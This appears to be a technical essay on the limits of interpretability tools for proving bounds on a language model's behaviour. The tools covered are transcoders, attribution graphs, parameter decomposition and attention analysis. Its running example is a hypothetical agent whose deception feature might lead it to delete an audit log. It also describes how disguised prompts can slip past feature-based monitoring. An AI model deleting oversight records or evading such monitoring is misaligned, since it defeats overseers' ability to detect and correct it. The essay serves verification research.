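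The company's most useful claim was a limit on the difference d makes. That limit already allowed for any background, so an error that stays the same whether d is on or off cancels out. But errors can depend on d. Holding d at zero changes the input to every later MLP layer, which changes the error of that layer's transcoder, and this change can affect c. An attribution graph leaves out this path because it treats errors as constants.

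In the earlier example, d could add at most 3 to the pre-activation of c through the intermediate feature m, and could raise the log-odds of deletion by at most 2. Suppose there are three MLP layers between d and c, and each has a reconstruction error of length 2 whether d is on or off. Turning d on can then change each error by a vector of length up to 4. That shifts c's pre-activation by up to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per layer, or 3.6 in total. Together with the 3 from m, this is enough to take c from just below its threshold to its ceiling of 8.3, which still holds because it depends only on the length of the vector that c reads. At 0.4 per unit of c, d can now raise the log-odds by up to 3.3, which multiplies the odds of deletion by about 27, compared with 7.4 before. Any direct effect of the errors on the delete logit would add to this.

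The discussion above used a typical error, but a claim for all inputs needs the *largest* error that any input can produce, and the published figures are averages. An average of 11.5% could come from perfect reconstruction on 999 tokens in a thousand and an error more than ten times as long as a typical output on the remaining one. Measuring more tokens helps only with the on-distribution claim, through the same 3/n bound as behavioural testing.

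It is possible to calculate a limit on the reconstruction error that holds for every input, because normalisation fixes the length of the MLP's input and so limits the outputs of both the MLP and the transcoder. The simplest calculation adds up every feature's greatest possible contribution. For a transcoder with 24,576 features, each with a ceiling of 5 and a decoder vector of length 1, the sum is about 123,000, compared with an output of length 6. A more careful calculation would give a much smaller number, but it would have to rule out inputs on which very many features fire at once, and training on ordinary text doesn't rule them out.

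### A request the features missed

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where reconstruction errors hid nearly everything of interest. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, but disguised the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not be used to trace which features had detected the request.

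The researchers were not surprised, because the prompt was unlike the CLT's training text. The model still refused, so whatever it computed about the scrambled words was present in its activations, and the CLT assigned most of it to the error. Ameisen and colleagues chose this single prompt to illustrate a limitation, so it can't tell us how often such cases occur, but it shows that a signal strong enough to decide a safety-relevant response can start almost entirely outside the features.

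Someone who wants the agent to delete the audit log could disguise the request in a similar way, and the signal that reaches c might never pass through d or any other labelled feature. Virtual weights would then not account for the request's effect on c, yet an all-inputs claim is worth having because of inputs like this.

Features can miss part of a signal on ordinary prompts too. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting a feature to zero barely changed the model's output, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely even when the features play the expected role. If the error carries part of the deception signal, holding d at zero leaves that part in place, and E(d, x) understates what deception contributes to the decision.

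### Would more features remove the error?

Some of the error comes from concepts that have no feature yet. A larger dictionary would reduce the error but might not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error of sparse autoencoders falls as the dictionary grows, but towards a floor above zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what makes up this unexplained part, which interpretability researchers call *dark matter*. They used autoencoders for three open models, two of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation vector x:

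> r(x) ≈ B · x + constant

They fitted B on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. It would have explained none if the errors were random noise. The *linear error* is the part that B predicts, and the *nonlinear error* is the rest.

In the middle layers, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. In other layers, nonlinear error shrank somewhat as autoencoders grew. Larger autoencoders also had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

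Engels and colleagues then checked whether the nonlinear error consists of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. They trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest but consistent with the results on size. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error slightly and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The nonlinear part also matters to the model's predictions, since putting either part back into the model improved them roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

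The split is useful for a claim based on weights because the matrix B is the same on every input, so the linear part of a transcoder's error could be added to the fixed weights. A feature in an earlier layer with decoder vector v would then have a fixed extra effect of e · (B · v) per unit of activation on a later feature with encoder vector e. Some transcoders already include such a linear path, called a skip connection. But B links nearly every earlier feature to nearly every later one, which adds to the weights discussed in the previous section, which are already hard to sort. The nonlinear part of the error would still vary with the input.

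This evidence comes from autoencoders, which reconstruct activations at one place, whereas transcoders imitate a computation, so their errors may behave differently. The floor for nonlinear error is extrapolated from the sizes that Engels and colleagues could test. B was fitted to ordinary text, so the remainder could be much larger on an unusual prompt.

A different approach keeps the leftover in the weights from the start. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that transcoders make it hard to predict how a network will behave on a new distribution, because they have a different mathematical form from the network. Their method is a version of the weight splitting described in the previous section. For each weight matrix W, it also keeps a matrix Δ of whatever the simple matrices leave over:

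> W = (sum of simple matrices) + Δ

This equation holds exactly, and Δ doesn't depend on the input. If Δ can stretch a vector by at most a factor of s, it adds at most s × ‖x‖ to the output of that matrix for every x, including untested inputs. A transcoder's error has no such simple limit.

The drawback is that the MLP's neurons stay in place. The effect of one simple matrix on another passes through them and so depends on the prompt, a difficulty that virtual weights avoided. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than the agent on the company's servers.

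## Can a replacement model match the outputs by a different mechanism?

Researchers can measure reconstruction error on any input they have. But even a replacement model with no error on the whole training distribution could compute its outputs by different steps from the original, so the two may disagree on other inputs. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a replacement model uses the same internal steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues say that even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a different function from the original model's and make large errors elsewhere.

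Here is how that could happen with the audit log. Suppose one MLP layer of the agent has two neurons that write to the delete command. The first passes on g, the activation of a feature for an administrator asking for the deletion. The second fires only when the deception feature, d, is above 6. The layer writes

> g + ReLU(d − 6)

In the transcoder's training text, d never exceeds 5, so the second neuron never activates. A transcoder with a single feature that copies g reproduces the layer perfectly on that text, and its weights contain no path from d to the delete command. But d's upper bound is 8.3. If d reaches 8 on an input where nobody has asked for a deletion, the original layer writes 2 and the transcoder writes 0.

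### A transcoder that memorises

In that example, the training text never used part of the mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can also misrepresent a mechanism that the training data uses all the time. Because a transcoder models a computation, it can have readable features and a low error and still misdescribe that computation. Olah presents the note as very preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

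The toy layer replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons do this exactly for each number:

> |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A faithful transcoder should have one feature for each of these neurons. When each input number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly the expected features.

Olah then made a single input, p, account for 5% of the training data. It has a 1 in each of its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that is active on p and writes p:

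> contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ × (p · x) − b)

where λ and b are learned constants. Such a feature would be correct if the layer had memorised p, as language models do memorise some passages. But the layer only takes absolute values and does nothing special with p.

The sparsity penalty causes this memorisation. On p, the faithful transcoder needs three active features, one for each 1, while the memorising transcoder needs one. Both reconstruct p equally well, and when p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how heavily training penalises activity.

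The three ordinary features changed too, so that they no longer activate on p. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects other inputs. Suppose that inputs have no negative values, so the layer only has to copy its input, and that no training input except p has more than one non-zero number. The memorised feature has λ = 1 and b = 2. The first ordinary feature computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) and writes to the first position of the output, and the other two are built the same way.

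| Input | In the training data? | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The transcoder makes no error on its training data but outputs half the correct value on the new combination. Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models meet both conditions Olah identified.

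### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The remedy Olah tried uses the layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the real layer's first output depends only on the first input. With the memorised feature, it depends on all three, so the Jacobians differ even though the outputs agree. Olah added a penalty on this difference to the training loss:

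> ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating both matrices in full would take too much compute, so the training multiplies each by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. The memorised feature disappeared, but the features for the first three places stayed slightly distorted.

Olah doesn't claim this solution is ideal. A transcoder can satisfy the Jacobian penalty with features that have large weights and very negative biases. These features strongly affect the slope, but their activations are so small that they add little to the sparsity penalty. An exact Jacobian match may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, those neurons also carry parts of other features, so the Jacobian includes small terms unrelated to the active feature.

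Jacobian matching would not help with the neuron that fires when d exceeds 6. That neuron never fires on the training text, so its output and slope are both zero there, and the transcoder already matches both. The penalty can correct errors in how the transcoder models the layer on the training data, but not errors about parts of the layer that the data never activates.

One reason to expect the mismatch to be limited is that each single-layer transcoder has to reproduce the model's true state after every layer, with only one non-linear step. Olah compares this to forcing a sorting program to match another program's memory after every operation, which would probably make the two programs the same. Cross-layer transcoders relax this constraint, because one feature can write to the outputs of much later layers.

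### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of a replacement model matching the output by a different mechanism. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". In the graph built with single-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other. The graph built with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is much easier to read, but it has Copenhagen features only in the first layer and does not show this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the original model does compute its answer this way.

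Training encourages cross-layer transcoders to match a model's outputs by a different mechanism, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The paper uses a two-layer network with hand-set weights, so the network's mechanism is known. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each either 1 or −1, and computes whether A differs from B and C differs from D. The first layer has four neurons, ReLU(A − B − 1), ReLU(B − A − 1) and the same two for C and D. One neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If only one pair of inputs differs, the sum is 1 and the neuron outputs 0. If both differ, the sum is 2 and it outputs 1.

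With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn the two steps.

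The incentive to skip a step comes from how the penalty counts decoders. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to further layers adds little to the penalty, which usually uses the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature with four decoders of length 1 has a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such decoder each have a total penalty of 4. Skipping a step therefore lowers the loss whenever the shortcut reconstructs the outputs well enough.

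In real models the evidence is indirect. A CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained under matched conditions had similar numbers in all layers. In CLT graphs for prompts given to Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the output came from the first two layers.

The researchers also looked at how Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Single-layer transcoders had late features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features changed the completion from "sell" to "selling". The CLT had no such features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The researchers say that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an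 artefact of the single-layer transcoders. One commenter thought the case might show only that this CLT had missed a feature.

Skipping a step matters for a safety claim because other features could act through that step. Suppose that in the original model d activates an intermediate feature m, and m activates c, the feature that raises the logit of the delete command. A CLT might omit m and have d write directly to c's input. If a feature for urgent deadlines can also activate m in the original model but never did so in the training text, the CLT's weights would contain no route from deadlines to deletion.

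### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues checked faithfulness by changing features and comparing the effects with what their graphs predict. In one test, on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much every later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the effects identically. The predictions therefore help identify which effects are large, but the test did not distinguish positive effects from negative ones. It also covered at most a few layers at a time, and direct links pass such a test almost automatically.

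A second, more general test compared how activations in later layers shifted when the original model and the local replacement model for a prompt were given the same change, such as altering one early feature. The two models start in exactly the same state, and attention patterns stayed frozen in both.

One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine, even a predicted shift of the ideal length would leave a squared error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so nearly all of the error at this distance comes from the difference in direction.

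Over the following layers, the direction of the predicted shift gets gradually less accurate, and its size can become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is partly responsible, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model does not. Dictionaries with more features did slightly worse on direction and markedly worse on size. Single-layer transcoders had similar cosines, and in the largest ones the errors built up slightly faster after several layers.

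These results appear to conflict with the many experiments in the same work in which changing features had the expected effect, but those experiments were much coarser. The researchers usually changed a group of related features together, checked the direction of the effect, and used whichever layer gave the strongest effect.

The second test is the relevant one for the audit log because E(d, x) depends on how everything after d responds when d is held at zero. If the delete command is many layers downstream of d, the company needs the replacement model's prediction of that response at the point where the prediction is least reliable.

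### What a proof about the replacement model implies

Write M(x) for the log-odds of the delete command in the original model and R(x) for the log-odds in the replacement. Suppose the company proves that R(x) is below −20 for every x. That implies nothing about M(x), which is a different function. To carry the result over, the company needs a number δ such that

> |M(x) − R(x)| ≤ δ for every x

It then knows that M(x) is below −20 + δ.

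A limit on d's influence is harder to carry over to the original model. E(d, x) is the difference between two runs, and each can be off by up to δ, so a limit of ε in the replacement becomes ε + 2δ in the original. With the earlier limit of 2 and a δ of 1, d could raise the log-odds of deletion by 4, multiplying the odds by about 55 instead of 7.4. The bound δ must also hold for the runs in which d is held at zero, a state the original model might never reach on its own.

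None of the tests described so far gives a δ, because they average over chosen prompts and a δ has to hold on the worst input. A δ could be derived from the weights of the two models, but that would again mean analysing the original's neurons.

Researchers disagree about how much the mechanism matters. In a comment on the cross-layer transcoder work, Jacob Drori wrote that faithfulness is about how a circuit generalises to unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers behind that work replied that two programs can multiply numbers by different procedures and still agree on every input. Drori answered that he cares about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Both points apply here. If the company only wants to know whether the agent will delete the log, a small δ is enough, whatever the mechanism. If it wants to know whether *deception* can cause the deletion,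 it needs to know what d does inside the original, and matching outputs don't show that.

### Splitting the original weights

Parameter decomposition, the weight splitting described earlier, doesn't need a δ because its pieces add up to exactly the original model. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), each piece was as large as the model, with a value for every weight, so the method takes a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims, including simple pieces, but saves memory by using rank-one matrices, which each read one direction and write one direction. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and researchers later applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small.

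Bushnaq and colleagues made the test of which pieces matter stricter. They train a second network alongside to predict how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. A piece rated 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without changing the model's output. Removing all the unimportant pieces together is a weaker test because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to the delete logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the logit by 5.

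There are too many combinations to test them all. The stochastic method removes random amounts. The newer method also uses gradient ascent to search for the combination that does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

The method covers the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings of a 67-million-parameter model, the largest decomposed in this way. It uses about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 important at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71, and removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, the level the original model reached after about 27% of its training. With between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. So this method doesn't seem to suffer from feature splitting.

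The comparison with transcoders is more mixed. Transcoders trained with their usual objectives damaged the model's predictions more than a decomposition with equally many active parts did. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods on matched objectives, the decomposition lost this advantage, but it still performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

The harshest test runs the search for damaging combinations for longer. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities, where 0 means the probabilities are identical.

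| Search steps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At 160 search steps, the pieces rated unimportant can ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable anyway. One reason, according to a commenter who works on these methods, is that an unrestricted search can exploit random noise and break even an accurate circuit. But the result limits what the company could do with the decomposition. The sum is exact as long as the company keeps every piece. Once it sets some aside as irrelevant to deletion, it relies on ratings that a trained network produced from ordinary text, and those ratings fail under a thorough search.

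Exactness also doesn't remove interference. Turner and colleagues point out that pieces in different layers still communicate through the residual stream, where multiplying what one piece writes by what another reads gives a virtual weight between them. Turner and colleagues expect these virtual weights to show the same kind of interference as the weights between transcoder features, but did not measure it. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise say that superposition causes more interactions between pieces than matter for the output. They consider parameter decomposition more or less ready for larger models, but have not yet reported a decomposition of one.

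### Training for sparse connections

Another approach is to use sparsely connected CLTs, which Turner and colleagues describe among related work. These mask the virtual weights during training so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. If c depended on ten features instead of millions, the worst-case sums in the pathway argument would be far smaller. But masking removes connections only from the transcoder, not from the original model, so the company would still need a δ, and the restriction could make δ larger.

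Gao and colleagues (2025) applied the constraint to the language model itself. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then used a pruning method to extract a small circuit for each of several narrow tasks. Before pruning, there is no replacement model, because the sparse transformer is itself the model being studied. Capability falls as the weights get sparser, although this trade-off improves with scale.

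Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated this work on models up to 3,072 dimensions wide, trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But he found several signs that the models were not using them.

Drori tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. For sentences like "when Rita went home", the real task is to predict "she" or "he". Drori changed the targets so the right answer was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Since the method can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds for real behaviours are weak evidence of how the model produces them.

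In another case, the original model used an attention head that attended to the earlier name. Pruning removed the parts that compute where the head attends, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value components that respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. Some nodes also changed meaning. For example, one had negative activations on female names in the pruned circuit and positive activations on male names in the full model.

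The result closest to the company's problem comes from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first person. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached a good score, and many of these produced circuits that used only this shortcut. On sentences with two people of the same gender, those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average. Runs that differed only in their random start could therefore produce circuits that behaved in opposite ways on kinds of sentences not used in pruning.

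Drori blames the pruning, which searches for the smallest circuit with a low loss, and doesn't take his results as evidence against training models with sparse weights. He expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because nobody prunes them by directly optimising the output, but says that somebody should check. To make a claim about all inputs, the company would have to reason about every non-zero weight in the sparse model. A small circuit extracted from it would be another replacement model, and the company would still have to account for any differences between the two.

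### Layers that need no replacement

A *bilinear MLP* has no neurons that switch on and off with the prompt. It multiplies the input by two different matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry. For any direction u that a later layer might read, the layer's contribution is

> u · MLP(x) = xᵀ Q x

where Q is a matrix computed from the weights and from u. Since Q is the same for every input, so is the effect of any two input features together, which for feature vectors a and b is 2 aᵀ Q b, multiplied by their two activations. No stand-in is involved, and the formula has no error term.

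It also gives a limit that holds for every input. If the largest eigenvalue of Q (the most that Q can stretch a vector without turning it) is positive, then xᵀ Q x can't exceed that eigenvalue times the squared length of x. Normalisation fixes the squared length at 768 in a model with 768 dimensions, so an eigenvalue of 0.002 would limit the layer's push towards u to about 1.5.

The company would have to build its agent this way, because a standard MLP has no exact bilinear form. Superposition would still create interference, now among pairs of features. The limit also loosens with depth, because each layer squares what the previous ones produced. Q describes only what an MLP layer does with its input vector. Part of that vector comes from attention, which mixes in information from other tokens in proportions that depend on the prompt.

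## What happens to the claim when attention is not held fixed?

The limits on d's influence so far are based on the assumption that the agent's attention patterns are the same on every input. An attention pattern is a table of weights that sets how much information moves to each token from each earlier token, and the model computes new patterns for every prompt. The company therefore needs to know what effect d can have by changing these patterns.

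### Where a head attends and what it moves

A head's QK (query-key) calculation sets where it attends. For a token at position t and an earlier token at position s, with vectors x_t and x_s, the head computes

> score(t, s) = x_t · (W_QK · x_s)
>
> attention(t, s) = e^score(t, s) / (sum of e^score(t, u) over all positions u up to t)

The second line is a softmax, which turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The OV (output-value) calculation then gives what the head moves:

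> output at t = Σ_s attention(t, s) × (W_OV · x_s)

Training fixes both matrices. If a feature with decoder vector v has activation z at position s, its contribution through this head to a later feature with encoder vector e at position t is

> contribution = z × attention(t, s) × (e · W_OV · v)

The last factor is a virtual weight through the head, and it is the same on every input. Dunefsky and colleagues split a head's contribution this way, as do Golimblevskaia and colleagues. A contribution through a head has one more factor that depends on the prompt than a contribution through a direct virtual weight.

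Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of the virtual weight between two features through a single head determines whether the first can push the second up or down through that head, on every input. With several heads, the direction of the combined effect can change with the input. If the virtual weight from feature d to feature c is 0.5 through one head and −0.5 through another, d pushes c up on prompts where the first head attends more strongly to d's token and down on prompts where the second does.

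Direct virtual weights connect features only at the same token. Features at different tokens can influence each other only through attention, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) points out. The text about hiding things from a supervisor may come thousands of tokens before the agent chooses its command. Unless d is active again at that later token, the direct weight from d to c contributes nothing to c there. The global weights that Ameisen and colleagues read without a prompt leave out every path through an attention head.

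### Influence that leaves no edge

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. If d changes where a head attends, no edge from d represents that change.

Suppose the agent's context contains a policy on keeping logs and a request to clear out old files. Feature r has an activation of 5 on the request, and the virtual weight from r to c through one head is 0.5. The policy adds nothing to c, whose threshold is 2. Suppose that d, when active at the last token, raises the head's attention score for tokens where r is active.

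| Activation of d | Score for the policy | Score for the request | Attention to the request | Input to c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 2.2 |

With d active, c fires. The graph for that prompt has an edge of 2.2 from r to c and no edge from d, so an ordinary request appears to have caused the deletion. Holding d at zero in the real model would reveal d's effect on c, because the attention pattern would change back. The effect would not show up in Ameisen and colleagues' broad faithfulness test, because they froze attention in both of the models they compared.

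Attribution graphs also freeze the normalisation divisors, so they leave out another way d can affect c. Suppose the residual stream has length 40 before normalisation and d adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The length becomes 50, so after normalisation every other contribution shrinks to 80%. A feature that was receiving 2.4 now receives 1.92, and if its threshold is 2 it stops firing, even though d has no virtual weight to it. If that feature was inhibiting c, c can now fire.

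A claim for all inputs would therefore need both an upper and a lower limit on each divisor. The lower limit is hard to get because vectors in the residual stream can partly cancel. A model built with batch normalisation could avoid the problem, since batch normalisation can be folded entirely into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues expected that it could replace layer normalisation.

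### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues report that freezing attention makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word and not "visiting" or "sad".

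The likely explanation is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Elhage and colleagues had found such heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards on this example.

The other example asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model picked the right year. The researchers found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers. Their experiments showed that these features were crucial, but they could only conjecture how the features steered attention.

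Agents often face a similar choice. The prompt typically lists the commands an agent may issue, and the model can select one by attending to it. A graph of the decision to delete the log might show only that the model copied the delete command from the list. The same OV link would also appear if an administrator had asked for the deletion.

### Allowing any attention pattern

One way to make a claim for all inputs is to ignore how the model computes its patterns and allow every possible one. Since attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, a head's output is a weighted average of the vectors W_OV · x_s, and an average can't exceed its largest item. If normalisation gives every x_s the length √n, then for any pattern

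> contribution of the head to c ≤ ‖W_OVᵀ · e_c‖ × √n

where e_c is c's encoder vector. The bound is valid because the true pattern is one of those it covers.

Suppose that first length is 0.05 for every head in a model with 768 dimensions. Each head can add at most 0.05 × 27.7, about 1.4, to the pre-activation of c. d can change the total by up to twice as much, about 2.8, by redirecting a head from the token that lowers c most to the one that raises it most. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small could together change it by about 400.

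The earlier ceiling of 8.3 on c's activation is far lower than this. It limits d's effect through c to 3.3 in log-odds, and the company can establish that limit without studying any path from d. Attention heads can also write to the delete logit without going through c.

The bound is loose because it ignores the QK calculation, which often contains the decisive step. On the multiple-choice question, a bound over all attention patterns allows the heads to attend to any of the three letters, so it is consistent with all three answers.

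The company could tighten the bound by limiting the scores. If no two scores in a head can differ by more than Δ, and there are T tokens to attend to, the attention on any one token is at most

> 1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^−Δ)

With 1,000 tokens and Δ = 4, the bound is about 5%. With Δ = 10 it is 96%, barely below 100%. An induction head must be able to single out one token in a long text, so its Δ must be large, and the refinement helps least with the most important heads. An attacker could also weaken the bound by writing a short prompt, which makes T small.

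Working layer by layer, a computer can calculate bounds like these without listing paths. But finding out which fixed links could carry a signal from d to c means looking at the paths themselves. In GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, a signal can pass through any one head at each layer or skip the layer, which gives

> 13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³

paths from the first layer to the last, even if none of them goes through an MLP layer. Each has its own fixed weight, the product of the OV matrices along it with the two feature vectors. On a given prompt, the model multiplies that weight by every attention weight on the path. The weights can't simply be added up in advance, because each prompt scales them differently. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

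### Explaining scores by pairs of features

The alternative is to explain the scores. Since a score is a product of two vectors with a matrix between them, one can write each vector as a sum of features and multiply out:

> score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j z_i(t) × z_j(s) × (v_i · W_QK · v_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token, has a fixed *pair weight*, v_i · W_QK · v_j. In the audit-log example, d and r each had an activation of 5, so a pair weight of 0.16 would add 5 × 5 × 0.16 = 4 to the score for the request.

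Ameisen and colleagues warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity". With a dictionary of 24,576 features, each head would have about 604 million pair weights, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have 87 billion in total. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) nevertheless defines a weight for every pair of autoencoder features at a head, and uses these weights to look for features that concentrate their attention on a few others and for "hubs" that attract attention from many.

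In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied, attention comes before any MLP layer, so attention scores depend on tokens and positions instead of features. The model's QK tables account for about 105 million of its 331 million virtual weights. Any two tokens at given positions have the same attention score in every text, which makes formal proofs about small attention-only models easier. But the tables contain the same mixture of helpful, harmful and irrelevant weights as the rest of the model.

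Even a complete table of pair weights doesn't determine the attention pattern, because the softmax normalizes each token's score against the scores of all the others. In the example, suppose the context also contains a third passage, unrelated to logs, that the head scores at 6. The scores for the policy and the request stay at 2 and 4, but attention to the request falls from 0.88 to 0.12, the input to c drops to 0.3, and c doesn't fire. Whether d can make c fire therefore depends on everything else in the context, and an attacker can change the result by removing a passage unrelated to either feature.

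*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) has to deal with the same competition. It turns the terms of the sum into readable rules, each of which matches one feature followed later by another and makes an output feature more or less likely. Each rule is true of its term on every input, but it doesn't determine how much that term counts in a particular text.

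### What feature pairs explained in Claude

Kamath and colleagues used this expansion to revisit both prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each edge in an attribution graph, they calculated how much each head contributed, then listed the feature pairs that contributed most to the head's score.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found two steps. Some heads first copied information from "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally". Their attention scores came mainly from pairs of a first-name feature with a feature for titles that precede a name. When the model reached the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle, and these two effects added together. When the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the QK calculation of these heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common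 names for aunts instead.

The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, a company that found and cut one route from d to c through attention might see another head take over.

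On the multiple-choice question, the heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not find out how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

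These experiments give good evidence of why the heads attended where they did on the prompts tested. They don't show what a head does on other prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect a head to have only the role they observed. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads that was built partly because heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a narrow dataset. The method used in these experiments also can't automatically find which competing tokens received less attention, or why.

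To explain attention without tracing an exponential number of paths, Kamath and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They lost the fixed links through MLP layers that transcoders had provided. Edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team had tried two alternatives, but both built up so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

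One of their findings does come from the weights alone. When Claude judges whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends to "banana" if the colour fits and another group if it doesn't. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second, so the first tends to match similar vectors and the second opposite ones. The eigenvalues are the same for every prompt, but they show only a tendency and don't limit what either group can do.

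### Replacing or simplifying attention layers

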